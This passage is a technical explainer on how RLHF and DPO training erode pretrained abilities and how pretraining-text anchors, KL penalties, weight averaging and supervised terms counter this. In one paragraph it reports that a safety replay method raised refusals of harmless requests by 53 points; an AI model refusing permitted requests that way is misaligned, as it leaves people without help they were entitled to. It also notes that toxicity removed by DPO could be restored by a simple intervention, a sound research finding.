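These scores come from models trained to judge answers. Two researchers, thanked in the acknowledgements, pointed out that the automatic scores overstated PPO's gains. If they were right, the scores may also overstate the losses from mixing in pretraining text. However, human raters confirmed that the smallest PPO-ptx model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. They found small but significant improvements over GPT-3 in the other PPO and PPO-ptx models.

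The small model might have done so badly because it lacked capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small transformers on English and then on Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on English. Models with spare capacity learned Spanish without losing English, but models close to saturation could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. It is not known whether the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model was close to saturation.

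The anchored models still performed much better than GPT-3 on customers' tasks. In tasks such as summarisation, where the answer had to come from a text in the prompt, labellers found invented information in 21 per cent of InstructGPT's outputs and 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

### Bias and toxicity

Winogender and CrowS-Pairs contain pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as gender. In one pair, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has completed the repair. Ouyang and colleagues computed the probability of each sentence, rescaled the two so that they summed to one, and took the entropy in bits:

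$$H = -P_1\log_2 P_1 - P_2\log_2 P_2$$

Scores range from 0 for a model that is certain to 1 for a model with no preference. Plain PPO averages 0.618 on Winogender, about the score of a model that splits its probability 85 to 15 on every pair. GPT-3's 0.735 corresponds to a split of roughly 79 to 21.

The entropy measures how strong a preference is, but not its direction. A model that gives "he" a probability of 0.9 for mechanics and "she" 0.9 for nurses has an entropy of 0.47, and so does a model with the opposite preferences. Anything that makes a model more certain overall will also lower its score, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened. The trained models seemed more certain of their outputs whether or not these were stereotypical. Some differences in probability may have nothing to do with prejudice. For example, one CrowS-Pairs item swaps the name Carl for Jerome, and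 one name may be more common in the training data.

With no instruction in the prompt, PPO-ptx matched GPT-3's entropy to within 0.01 on both tests at all three sizes. This shows that the anchor restored GPT-3's degree of certainty about ordinary sentences, which is roughly what we would expect from a term trained on ordinary text. It doesn't show that the anchor removed a bias PPO had introduced. The match disappeared when the prompt included an instruction. With an instruction to be respectful, PPO-ptx's entropy on CrowS-Pairs was 0.243, below both GPT-3's 0.362 and plain PPO's 0.270. By this measure, the instruction made the model more biased, which is another reason to treat the measure with caution.

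The toxicity scores follow a similar pattern. Perspective, an automatic classifier, scored continuations of 5,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. With no instruction, PPO made the two smaller models slightly less toxic than GPT-3 (0.213 against 0.228 at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.214 against 0.229 at 6 billion). Adding the pretraining mix returned the scores almost exactly to GPT-3's level (0.228 and 0.227). At 175 billion parameters, PPO had hardly reduced toxicity even without the mix.

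When told to be respectful, the largest PPO-ptx model was less toxic than GPT-3, and human raters agreed. When told to be biased and offensive, both it and plain PPO were much more toxic than GPT-3. The anchor can't be the main cause, since preference training made both models follow instructions, including bad ones, more closely than GPT-3 does. The anchor also had no consistent effect on toxicity under that instruction. PPO-ptx was a little less toxic than plain PPO at 175 billion parameters (0.400 against 0.427) but considerably more toxic at 6 billion (0.512 against 0.382).

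### Why an anchor preserves faults as well as abilities

The anchor weights all its text equally, so it preserves habits that preference training is supposed to remove, such as repeating medical myths or insults, as readily as abilities the developer wants to keep, such as translation. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the mix "may make certain undesirable behaviors more likely for some tasks" if the pretraining data contain those behaviours.

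They suggest filtering toxic content out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions to it. For filtering, they cite a 2021 method by Ngo and colleagues, which drops a document if a language model assigns a high probability to certain trigger phrases following it. Models pretrained on the remaining documents produced less harmful text but were slightly worse at language modelling. Such a filter should help most with toxicity. Misconceptions are harder to catch, because a page that recommends coughing during a heart attack may contain no toxic language.

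Two later studies support the idea that the content of pretraining text affects safety, although both varied the text used before preference training rather than the text in an anchor. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared models pretrained on safety-oriented data with standard models. After safety instruction tuning, both seldom complied with harmful requests. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the compliance rate nearly quadrupled in the standard models but rose only marginally in the safety-pretrained ones. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained copies of a model on a final 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text, then applied identical SFT and DPO. The choice of text affected how many refusals survived.

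After preference training, a model can often still produce the old behaviour. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make a small model, GPT2-medium, less toxic. The training bypassed what the model had learned in pretraining rather than removing it, and a simple intervention made the model toxic again. If the same is true of larger models, training with an anchor could bring back old faults without the model having to relearn them.

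However, further training on older data does not automatically revive old behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether models return to their earlier behaviour when developers continue to train them on harmless material, namely multiple-choice questions from a late stage of pretraining and Python exercises. Even after a substantial number of tokens, the models generally kept the level of misalignment they had at the end of post-training. Random web pages would be a harder test because they do contain the old behaviour.

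### Calibration, diversity and refusals in later work

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that measures truthfulness, calibration, diversity and refusals in models trained by reinforcement learning or on preferences, both with and without replayed pretraining text. Recent work on replay mostly addresses other questions. For example, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that mixing in generic web text made learning from a set of instruction-following tasks 1.87 times as data-efficient. The evidence on the four behaviours comes from related experiments.

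Mixing in pretraining data could plausibly restore calibration. When a calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 0.7, it is right about 70 per cent of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Suppose we multiply the probability of every answer above some threshold by a factor $s$ and rescale the rest to fit. If a value of $s$ other than 1 would lower the cross-entropy loss, the model has not yet reached a minimum of that loss, so training should remove such systematic over- or underconfidence. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even where they improve accuracy.

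Since a likelihood anchor uses the same loss as pretraining, it should push a model back towards calibration, at least on text like the anchor's own. The entropies on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs hint at this effect, but they matched GPT-3's only when the prompt contained no instruction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the loss that produces calibration also produces errors, so an anchor that restores a model's pretrained calibration may also bring back some of its false statements.

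Preference training also makes outputs less varied. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO greatly over-represent the majority's preference. This follows from the optimal policy for a reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. If 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, the difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model is $\log 1.5$. If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, the optimal policy's odds of choosing A over B are $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model chooses A 98 per cent of the time.

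Anchored training can preserve some of this variety. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model of 8 billion parameters to write database queries. The anchor was the starting model's own correct answers to questions it could already solve. They measured variety by Pass@16, the share of questions for which at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. On the Bird benchmark, ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question, lowered Pass@16 from 75.0 to 67.7. With the anchor, Pass@16 was 71.6, and single-attempt accuracy was also slightly higher than with ordinary GRPO (60.4 against 58.5).

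Li and colleagues tested a variant that used another measure of divergence and applied the anchor to all the training questions instead of only the easy ones. Pass@16 rose to 76.6, above the starting model, but single-attempt accuracy dropped to 57.4, below GRPO's. They liken their method to PPO-ptx, but it replays no pretraining text. Its anchor, correct answers to the training questions, is far more selective than random documents, so the result does not show that web text would preserve variety equally well.

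The nearest evidence on refusals comes from fine-tuning on a series of tasks. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan (2026) replayed refusals of harmful requests together with helpful answers to harmless ones. Training Mistral-7B on this text as ordinary supervised data cut the success rate of attacks to an average of 51 points below the base model's, but it also raised the rate of refusing harmless requests by 53 points. When Ruellan instead trained the model to match the base model's token probabilities, both rates stayed within about 5 points of the base model's. Raising the likelihood of a text can therefore push a behaviour well past its original level, and matching the base model's probabilities largely avoids this.

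Marek and colleagues found a similar contrast with pretraining text. They fine-tuned an instruction-following Llama model on Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Because Llama's pretraining data are not public, they replayed text from the corpus of another model, OLMo 3. Training on this text with the ordinary next-token loss made the model forget more than it did without replay, probably because the text was new to it. A KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on the same text close to its original ones almost eliminated forgetting. They measured forgetting by accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, so the results may not extend to truthfulness or refusals.

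## Could a stronger KL penalty or weight averaging do the same job?

PPO-ptx needs the original pretraining data and doubles the length of a run. A KL penalty needs only a frozen copy of the model, and PPO usually includes one already, so raising its coefficient is the simplest alternative to an anchor. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting the anchor weight $\gamma$ to zero and sweeping the KL coefficient up to 2.0, 100 times the default. The scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the validation reward fell sharply at high coefficients.

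A coefficient of 2.0 is severe because it subtracts 2.8 points of reward for a single token that is four times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, whereas the default subtracts 0.03. The policy could therefore hardly change its answers to customers, yet it still did worse than GPT-3 at answering questions about a passage.

In this sweep, the researchers measured the KL penalty from the original GPT-3. They report similar results when measuring it from the model used to start reinforcement learning. The choice could have mattered because that model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which can also lower benchmark scores. Of the two penalties, only the one measured from GPT-3 could restore what fine-tuning had removed, at least on customers' prompts.

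The KL penalty still helps when pretraining data is mixed in. With the mix, labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with a KL coefficient of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

### Why the penalty misses some of the damage

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data are critical for fixing the losses. But their anchor uses different text from the KL penalty and computes a forward KL divergence instead of a reverse one, and the sweep alone cannot show which difference matters.

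For small changes to the model, the direction of the divergence makes no difference. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the parameters since the reference policy. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use a standard approximation for the penalty, which up to a constant factor is

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta$$

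$F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the model's answers to the training prompts. It is the same for forward and reverse KL. Near the pretrained model, the anchor's spring-like pull comes from the same kind of formula, with $H$, the second derivatives of the pretraining loss, in place of $F$. So the KL penalty and the anchor differ mainly in which text they measure change on. If a change in the parameters leaves every answer to the training prompts the same, the KL penalty is zero for any $\beta$, even if the model becomes much worse at French.

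An illustration with two parameters shows what follows from this. Suppose that $a$ raises the reward but disturbs a second task, and that $b$ affects only the second task. The reward is $a$, and training maximises

$$a - \frac{\beta a^2}{2} - \frac{\gamma\,(a+b)^2}{2}$$

The KL penalty depends only on $a$, because $b$ has no effect on the prompts used in reinforcement learning. The loss on the second task is $(a+b)^2/2$. With $\beta = 1$ and no anchor, training sets $a = 1$ and leaves $b$ at zero, so this loss is 0.5. Halving it through the penalty alone requires raising $\beta$ to about 1.41, which lowers $a$ to 0.71 and reduces the reward by 29 per cent.

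With any $\gamma$ above zero, the best solution is $a = 1$ and $b = -1$. The second parameter cancels the damage from the first without reducing the reward. Without $b$, the best value is $a = 1/(\beta+\gamma)$, so raising $\gamma$ has the same effect as raising $\beta$.

Real models probably lie between these extremes, since a change that repairs one task usually disturbs something else. If moving $b$ has a cost of its own, $\kappa b^2/2$, the solution becomes

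$$a = \frac{1}{\beta + \dfrac{\gamma\kappa}{\gamma+\kappa}}, \qquad b = -\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\kappa}\,a$$

The anchor then acts on $a$ like an additional penalty of at most $\kappa$, however large $\gamma$ becomes.

| Remedy | $a$ (reward) | $b$ | Loss on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\beta = 1$) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Stronger penalty ($\beta = 1.41$) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Anchor, $b$ free | 1 | −1 | 0 |
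| Anchor with $\gamma = 1$, $b$ costly ($\kappa = 0.1$) | 0.92 | −0.83 | 0.003 |
| Anchor with $\gamma = 0.41$, $b$ unavailable | 0.71 | 0 | 0.25 |

The example ignores how long training takes to reach its end point. With a small $\gamma$, the gradient on $b$ is also small, so a short run may stop well before $b$ has cancelled the damage. This could be one reason OpenAI's scores recovered only once $\gamma$ reached about 20.

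### A KL penalty on pretraining text

If anchoring works because of the pretraining text, a KL penalty computed on that text should work as well as the next-token loss. Marek and colleagues compared the two for supervised fine-tuning. They pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With plain fine-tuning, the model forgot much of the original distribution. A KL penalty that kept its predictions on pretraining text close to its earlier ones led to the least forgetting, and the ordinary next-token loss on the same text led to only slightly more.

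The next-token loss on replayed text and the KL penalty are closely related. If the starting model wrote the text, they have the same gradient on average. The next-token loss is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only right answer, while the KL penalty uses the starting model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

This can also work when the pretraining corpus is unavailable. In the same experiment, text generated by the model itself worked about as well as the real pretraining data. An instruction-tuned model can produce such text too. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, it generated the beginnings of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python script. A KL penalty on these samples almost eliminated forgetting during later training on hardware code.

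Riemer and colleagues found that a KL penalty can help even when it is computed on the new task's own prompts. When they fine-tuned instruction-following Qwen models on tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines, the models trained with some KL coefficients forgot much less general knowledge and learned the new task just as well. This is consistent with OpenAI's sweep, because supervised fine-tuning normally has no KL penalty. Riemer and colleagues were comparing some penalty with none, while OpenAI was strengthening an existing one.

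Even so, Riemer and colleagues recommend combining the penalty with replay. Since Qwen's pretraining data are not public, they replayed OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and report that it was still very effective. But Marek and colleagues found that the next-token loss on a substitute corpus made forgetting worse for Llama. The experiments differ in model, corpus and fine-tuning method, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement. A developer who has only substitute text would do well to test it first, or to use it with a KL penalty, which worked in both studies.

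The KL penalty and replay require similar amounts of computation. Riemer and colleagues estimate that the KL penalty takes 1.5 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning, because the reference model also has to process every example. Replay takes $1+\rho$ times as much as ordinary fine-tuning, where $\rho$ is the number of replayed examples per new one, so the two are equal at $\rho = 0.5$.

Both studies concern supervised fine-tuning. The evidence on the KL penalty in reinforcement learning is mixed. The Qwen team's penalty protected some abilities but not code and mathematics, perhaps because their prompts covered general questions better than programming, though the team did not test this explanation. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting closely tracks the KL divergence on the new task, but in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), GRPO showed a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting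 with and without a KL penalty.

### Weight averaging

Weight averaging requires no extra term in training. The developer finishes preference training, takes the parameters from before and after it, and interpolates:

$$\theta_m = (1-m)\,\theta_{\mathrm{before}} + m\,\theta_{\mathrm{after}}$$

Weight averaging gives the old model at $m = 0$ and the new one at $m = 1$. A developer can make each intermediate model with only a pass over the stored weights, and so can test several values of $m$ after training and pick one. With an anchor or a KL penalty, every new coefficient requires a new training run.

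Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared weight averaging with a range of other remedies. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining data are public, and first trained it on conversations. For preference training, they mostly used rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. Over the rounds, the reward rose while scores on translation and reading comprehension steadily declined. Scores on common-sense questions first rose and then fell.

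All the remedies reduced the alignment tax, but they also lowered the reward somewhat. The alternatives to weight averaging included stopping early, penalising changes in the weights, keeping the model's predictions close to the old ones, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. At a given reward, averaging preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than nearly all of these.

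Lin and colleagues explain this by treating each feature that a model relies on as a weak clue that sometimes fails. If two models use partly different clues for related tasks, their average can draw on both sets and depends less on any single clue. Averaging should help most where the tasks have most in common, which they expected to be the lower layers of the network, where words get their basic representations. Averaging only those layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They then developed a version that picks a separate $m$ for each part of the network, and it did better than a single value on both OpenLLaMA-3B and the larger Mistral-7B.

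The two-parameter example suggests another, simpler reason. Suppose noise in training pushes $b$ from 0 to 0.5 while $a$ reaches 1. The loss on the second task is then 1.13. A KL penalty strong enough to lower $a$ to 0.7 leaves $b$ where it is, and the loss is 0.72. Averaging with $m = 0.7$ gives the same reward but shrinks both parameters, so the loss is 0.55. Averaging undoes part of every change, including those that don't show up on the training prompts. But it cannot make $b$ negative to compensate for $a$, as an anchor can.

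Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with the KL penalty in PPO, at coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. With coefficients below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward, and the researchers restarted failed runs from earlier checkpoints. A more stable PPO implementation might have made the penalty look better. Still, two teams using different models and coefficient ranges found that a stronger KL penalty was only a partial remedy.

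### Replay against weight averaging

The same study contains the most direct evidence against a pretraining mix. Lin and colleagues added random samples of OpenLLaMA's pretraining data to preference training, in amounts from a quarter to four times that of the preference data. This replay did better than weight averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and French-to-English translation, even though averaging used no pretraining data.

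Their explanation is that some abilities may have had too little replayed text to support them, because even the largest replay sample was a tiny part of OpenLLaMA's 1.2-trillion-token corpus. The paper gives the share as about 0.01 per cent in one place and 0.03 per cent in another, but the token counts in its appendix imply 0.13 per cent (four times 400 million tokens is 1.6 billion).

Whichever figure is right, the small share of pretraining data replayed cannot be the whole explanation. InstructGPT's mix contained at most about 4 billion tokens. GPT-3's training compute implies about 300 billion tokens of pretraining, so OpenAI replayed no more than about 1.4 per cent of them, yet this recovered three quarters of the few-shot translation performance that had been lost. The reliability of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population, and the two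 teams' samples were fairly similar in size.

Coverage could still matter for rare abilities. If one document in 100,000 contains French alongside its English translation, such documents contribute about 1/100,000 of the anchor's gradient. A larger random sample estimates that contribution more accurately but does not increase it. To protect translation better, a trainer would have to raise the anchor weight or select more bilingual text.

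The anchors also differed in strength. Lin and colleagues controlled this only through the amount of replayed text, using up to four tokens per token of preference data. OpenAI gave its pretraining text a weight of 27.8 and still found that four examples per episode were too few to reliably keep the pretraining loss down. The replay that did worse than weight averaging may therefore have been too weak to show how well a pretraining mix can work. It was also added to supervised training on the best of 32 answers, not to PPO.

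The result is still useful to a developer without the pretraining corpus, because averaging takes very little compute and was better on two of three groups of tests in this comparison. A developer can also use both methods, by training with an anchor and then averaging the resulting model with the starting model.

Weight averaging is not designed to repair losses already present in the model it averages towards. Lin and colleagues interpolated towards a model that had already been trained on conversations and measured the alignment tax from there, so their comparison excludes losses from that earlier training. A pretraining mix can repair those losses because its text comes from before that stage.

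### Do large models need an anchor at all?

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that small models did worse on standard tests after preference training, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without worked examples. The team did not mix in pretraining text. If this pattern held in general, only small models would need anchors.

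OpenAI's results do not fit that pattern. These are the points that plain PPO lost relative to GPT-3 when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| DROP (F1) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |

The largest model lost the most on all three. It started with the highest scores, so they had further to fall, but it also lost a larger share of its original SQuAD score than the smallest model did (26 per cent against 18 per cent). Size alone therefore doesn't reliably prevent these losses. We can't tell from this comparison what made the difference between the two companies' results, because they used different prompts, training data and starting models.

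Marek and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They pretrained models of various sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuned each to the same loss on mathematics. The larger models forgot less, as Anthropic's result would suggest, but a KL penalty on pretraining text reduced forgetting far more than extra size did. In the two-parameter example, a larger model is more likely to have a spare $b$, but training doesn't specifically favour using it unless the loss includes a term that depends on the second task.

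Training fewer parameters does not reliably prevent forgetting either. Riemer and colleagues trained LoRA matrices with less than 0.5 per cent as many parameters as the model, and found that this could still severely damage its general abilities. The matrices are small, but their product changes the network's full weight matrices. In Marek and colleagues' experiment with mathematics, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Low learning rates reduced forgetting in their tests, but training at a tenth of the rate takes roughly ten times as many steps. With replay, they could use a high rate without much forgetting.

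### A mathematical model of replay

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses replay in a setting simple enough for exact results. A model produces an old behaviour with probability $w$ and a new behaviour with probability $1-w$. Ideally, training would teach the new behaviour and leave the old one with a target probability $w^*$.

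Suppose first that training is supervised and uses only new data. If the two behaviours never produce the same output, the loss is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{new}}\,\|\,\pi_w) = \log\frac{1}{1-w} + \text{a term that does not depend on } w$$

This grows with $w$, so the best solution is $w = 0$. The model abandons the old behaviour, even if it could already produce both behaviours perfectly. If a fraction $\rho$ of the training data is replayed old text, the best solution is $w = \rho$. In this model, 5 per cent replay preserves a 5 per cent share for the old behaviour.

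Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL divergence to a target distribution. If that target gives the old behaviour a share $w^*$, training converges to that share without any replay. It also disturbs the old behaviour little while learning the new one. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, the bound on this disturbance is proportional to $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, which is 0.14 when $\delta = 4$ and 0.0003 when $\delta = 8$.

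Replay is still useful here because training uses finite batches. If $w$ is 1 per cent, a batch of 64 answers has a 53 per cent chance of containing no old behaviour, in which case the update reflects only the new behaviour. Drawing 5 per cent of samples from old data ($\rho = 0.05$) reduces that chance to 2 per cent. The trainer reweights the samples to keep the average gradient the same, and no weight exceeds $1/(1-\rho)$, or about 1.05.

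This kind of replay is not what PPO-ptx does. PPO-ptx adds the pretraining gradient without any correction, so it changes what the training aims for. The analysis also assumes that the target already contains the old behaviour in the right proportion, while in RLHF the reward and the KL penalty determine the target between them. A small extension of the model shows the consequence. Suppose that the new behaviour earns $g$ more points of reward than the old one, and that the reference policy gives the old behaviour the share $w_0$. With only a KL penalty, the best solution satisfies

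$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{w_0}{1-w_0}\,e^{-g/\beta}$$

With only an anchor on old text and $\gamma$ smaller than $g$, the old behaviour's share is $w = \gamma/g$. If $w_0 = 0.5$, the gap $g$ is one point and both methods use a coefficient of 0.2, that share is 0.7 per cent with the KL penalty and 20 per cent with the anchor. If the gap doubles, it falls to less than 0.01 per cent with the penalty and 10 per cent with the anchor.

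The anchor lowers average reward by preserving a larger share of the old behaviour. At a reward gap of one point, a model that shows the old behaviour a fifth of the time loses 0.2 points of average reward, which is a poor result if people wanted that behaviour gone. A KL coefficient of 0.72 would also preserve 20 per cent, with the same loss of reward. A stronger penalty can therefore replace the anchor when the old behaviour is an alternative answer to the training prompts. If those prompts never call for the old behaviour, raising the coefficient protects it only indirectly, by limiting everything else the model learns.

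## Why does direct preference optimisation need a supervised term?

In PPO-ptx, the anchor protects abilities that seldom come up in the preference data. The supervised term in DPO has a narrower purpose, which is to keep the chosen answers probable. DPO's gradient pushes up the probability of the chosen answer, but a model can also widen the margin between the chosen and rejected answers by making both less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further.

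### Two outcomes with the same loss

For one preference pair, let

$$\Delta_w = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}, \qquad \Delta_l = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

be the changes in log-probability since the reference policy. The margin is then $m = \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$, and the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Suppose that the reference policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer −22, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The table compares the starting point with two possible results of training. The supervised term is the chosen answer's average negative log-likelihood per token, for an answer of 20 tokens and an anchor weight $\alpha$ of 1.

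| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss | Supervised term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −20 | −22 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| Both answers fall | −25 | −45 | 1.8 | 0.153 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Chosen answer rises | −18 | −38 | 1.8 | 0.153 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

When both answers fall in probability, the chosen answer ends up about 148 times less probable than it was at the start. In the last row, it ends up about 7.4 times more probable. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, and only the supervised term differs. The sum is still lower when both answers fall than it was at the start, so an anchor of this weight discourages likelihood displacement without ruling it out. The weight would have to exceed 2.16 for that outcome to give a higher sum than no training.

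The DPO loss stays the same when the log-probabilities of both answers change by the same amount, because the change cancels, as $Z(x)$ does. The loss therefore does not measure the total probability of the two answers.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with three possible answers, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The only training example says that the first answer is better than the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has a probability of zero and the first does not. One solution splits the probability evenly between the first and third answers. Its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference policy, so a model could fit the data perfectly and still get worse. Adding the log-probability of the first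 answer to the objective leaves only one solution, in which that answer has a probability of 1.

A larger $\beta$ would not help here. Liu and colleagues point out that $\beta$ only changes the size of the gradient on each training example, while the supervised term also changes its direction.

### The gradient with and without the term

A real model starts from the reference policy and moves in small steps, so which solution it reaches depends on the gradient. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. Their result simplifies to

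$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_w} = -\frac{\beta s}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_l} = \frac{\beta s}{\pi_l}, \qquad s = \sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, $m$ grows and $s$ shrinks in proportion to $\pi_l^{\,\beta}$. The gradient on the chosen answer therefore vanishes. If $\beta$ is below 1, the gradient on the rejected answer grows without limit, because its denominator, $\pi_l$, shrinks faster than $s$. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops improving chosen answers and only suppresses rejected ones.

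However, the gradient on the rejected answer grows largely because it is measured per unit of probability. Networks adjust probabilities indirectly, through logits, the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Per unit of log-probability, the pushes on the two answers are $+\beta s$ and $-\beta s$, which are equal in size and shrink as the margin grows. *3D-Properties* also reports, in an appendix, gradients of similar scale for the tokens of both answers. The push on the chosen answer vanishes in either unit.

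A supervised term adds a constant push of $\alpha/|y_w|$ per unit of log-probability, where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer. Yan and colleagues derive the equivalent for a term that isn't divided by length. (Their printed loss has the wrong sign on this term, but the gradient is right.) The push doesn't depend on the rejected answer, so it remains when DPO's push has gone. For the 20-token answer above, both pushes start at 0.05. DPO's push falls to 0.014 at a margin of 1.8 and to below 0.001 at a margin of 5.

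A fading push explains why a chosen answer stops rising, but not why it falls. The fall comes from the parameters that the two answers share. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. After a small gradient step of size $\eta$ on this pair, the changes are approximately

$$\text{change in } \log\pi_w \approx \eta\beta s\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \text{change in } m \approx \eta\beta^2 s\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

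The margin can't shrink, because the second expression is never negative. The chosen answer becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be larger. The first condition is easy to meet, since answers to the same prompt often share many words and patterns, as Yan and colleagues note. Improbable tokens tend to have large gradients, so the second condition is more likely to hold when the model would rarely have written the rejected answer.

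With the supervised term, the chosen answer keeps rising as long as

$$\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2} < 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta s\,|y_w|}$$

Without the supervised term, the right-hand side is 1. With the term, the limit for the 20-token answer is 2 at the start and 4.5 at a margin of 1.8. A 500-token answer gets much less protection, with limits of 1.04 at the start and 1.14 at a margin of 1.8, because the supervised term divides by length and the DPO loss does not. Its limit reaches 4 only at a margin of about 5. These figures are for plain gradient steps on a single pair. In practice, the optimiser and the other pairs in the batch also affect the result.

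### Evidence that chosen answers fall

Yan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen answers first became more likely, then less likely, and probability moved to the two unseen answers. This shift was mild when the chosen and rejected answers both started with a probability of 0.12, which represented answers the model might have written itself. But they trained the toy model on the same few pairs for hundreds of epochs, so it exaggerates what happens to a language model in the usual one epoch or so.

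The effect also appears in full-sized models. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. With plain DPO, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training. When they added a supervised term with weight 1, it rose, and the model solved more test problems. The gap between correct and incorrect solutions widened in both cases, so a developer who monitored only that gap would have missed the difference in log-probability.

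The fall was steeper when Pang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions. An argument summarised in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) suggests why. Suppose that supervised fine-tuning has taught the reference policy the exact distribution of chosen answers. The average change in their log-probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0$$

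Any change to the model's answers must lower this average, because the reference policy already fits the chosen answers as well as possible. In real training, however, the reference policy fits imperfectly and a model can memorise the particular answers in its dataset, so some researchers go too far in concluding that DPO inevitably makes chosen answers less likely. But a reference policy that has had more supervised training on chosen answers has less room to improve on them.

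Displacement, a drop in the probability of the chosen answer, can be harmful or harmless depending on which answers gain that probability. Most prompts have many good answers, and shifting probability from one to an equally good paraphrase does no harm.

### The squeezing effect

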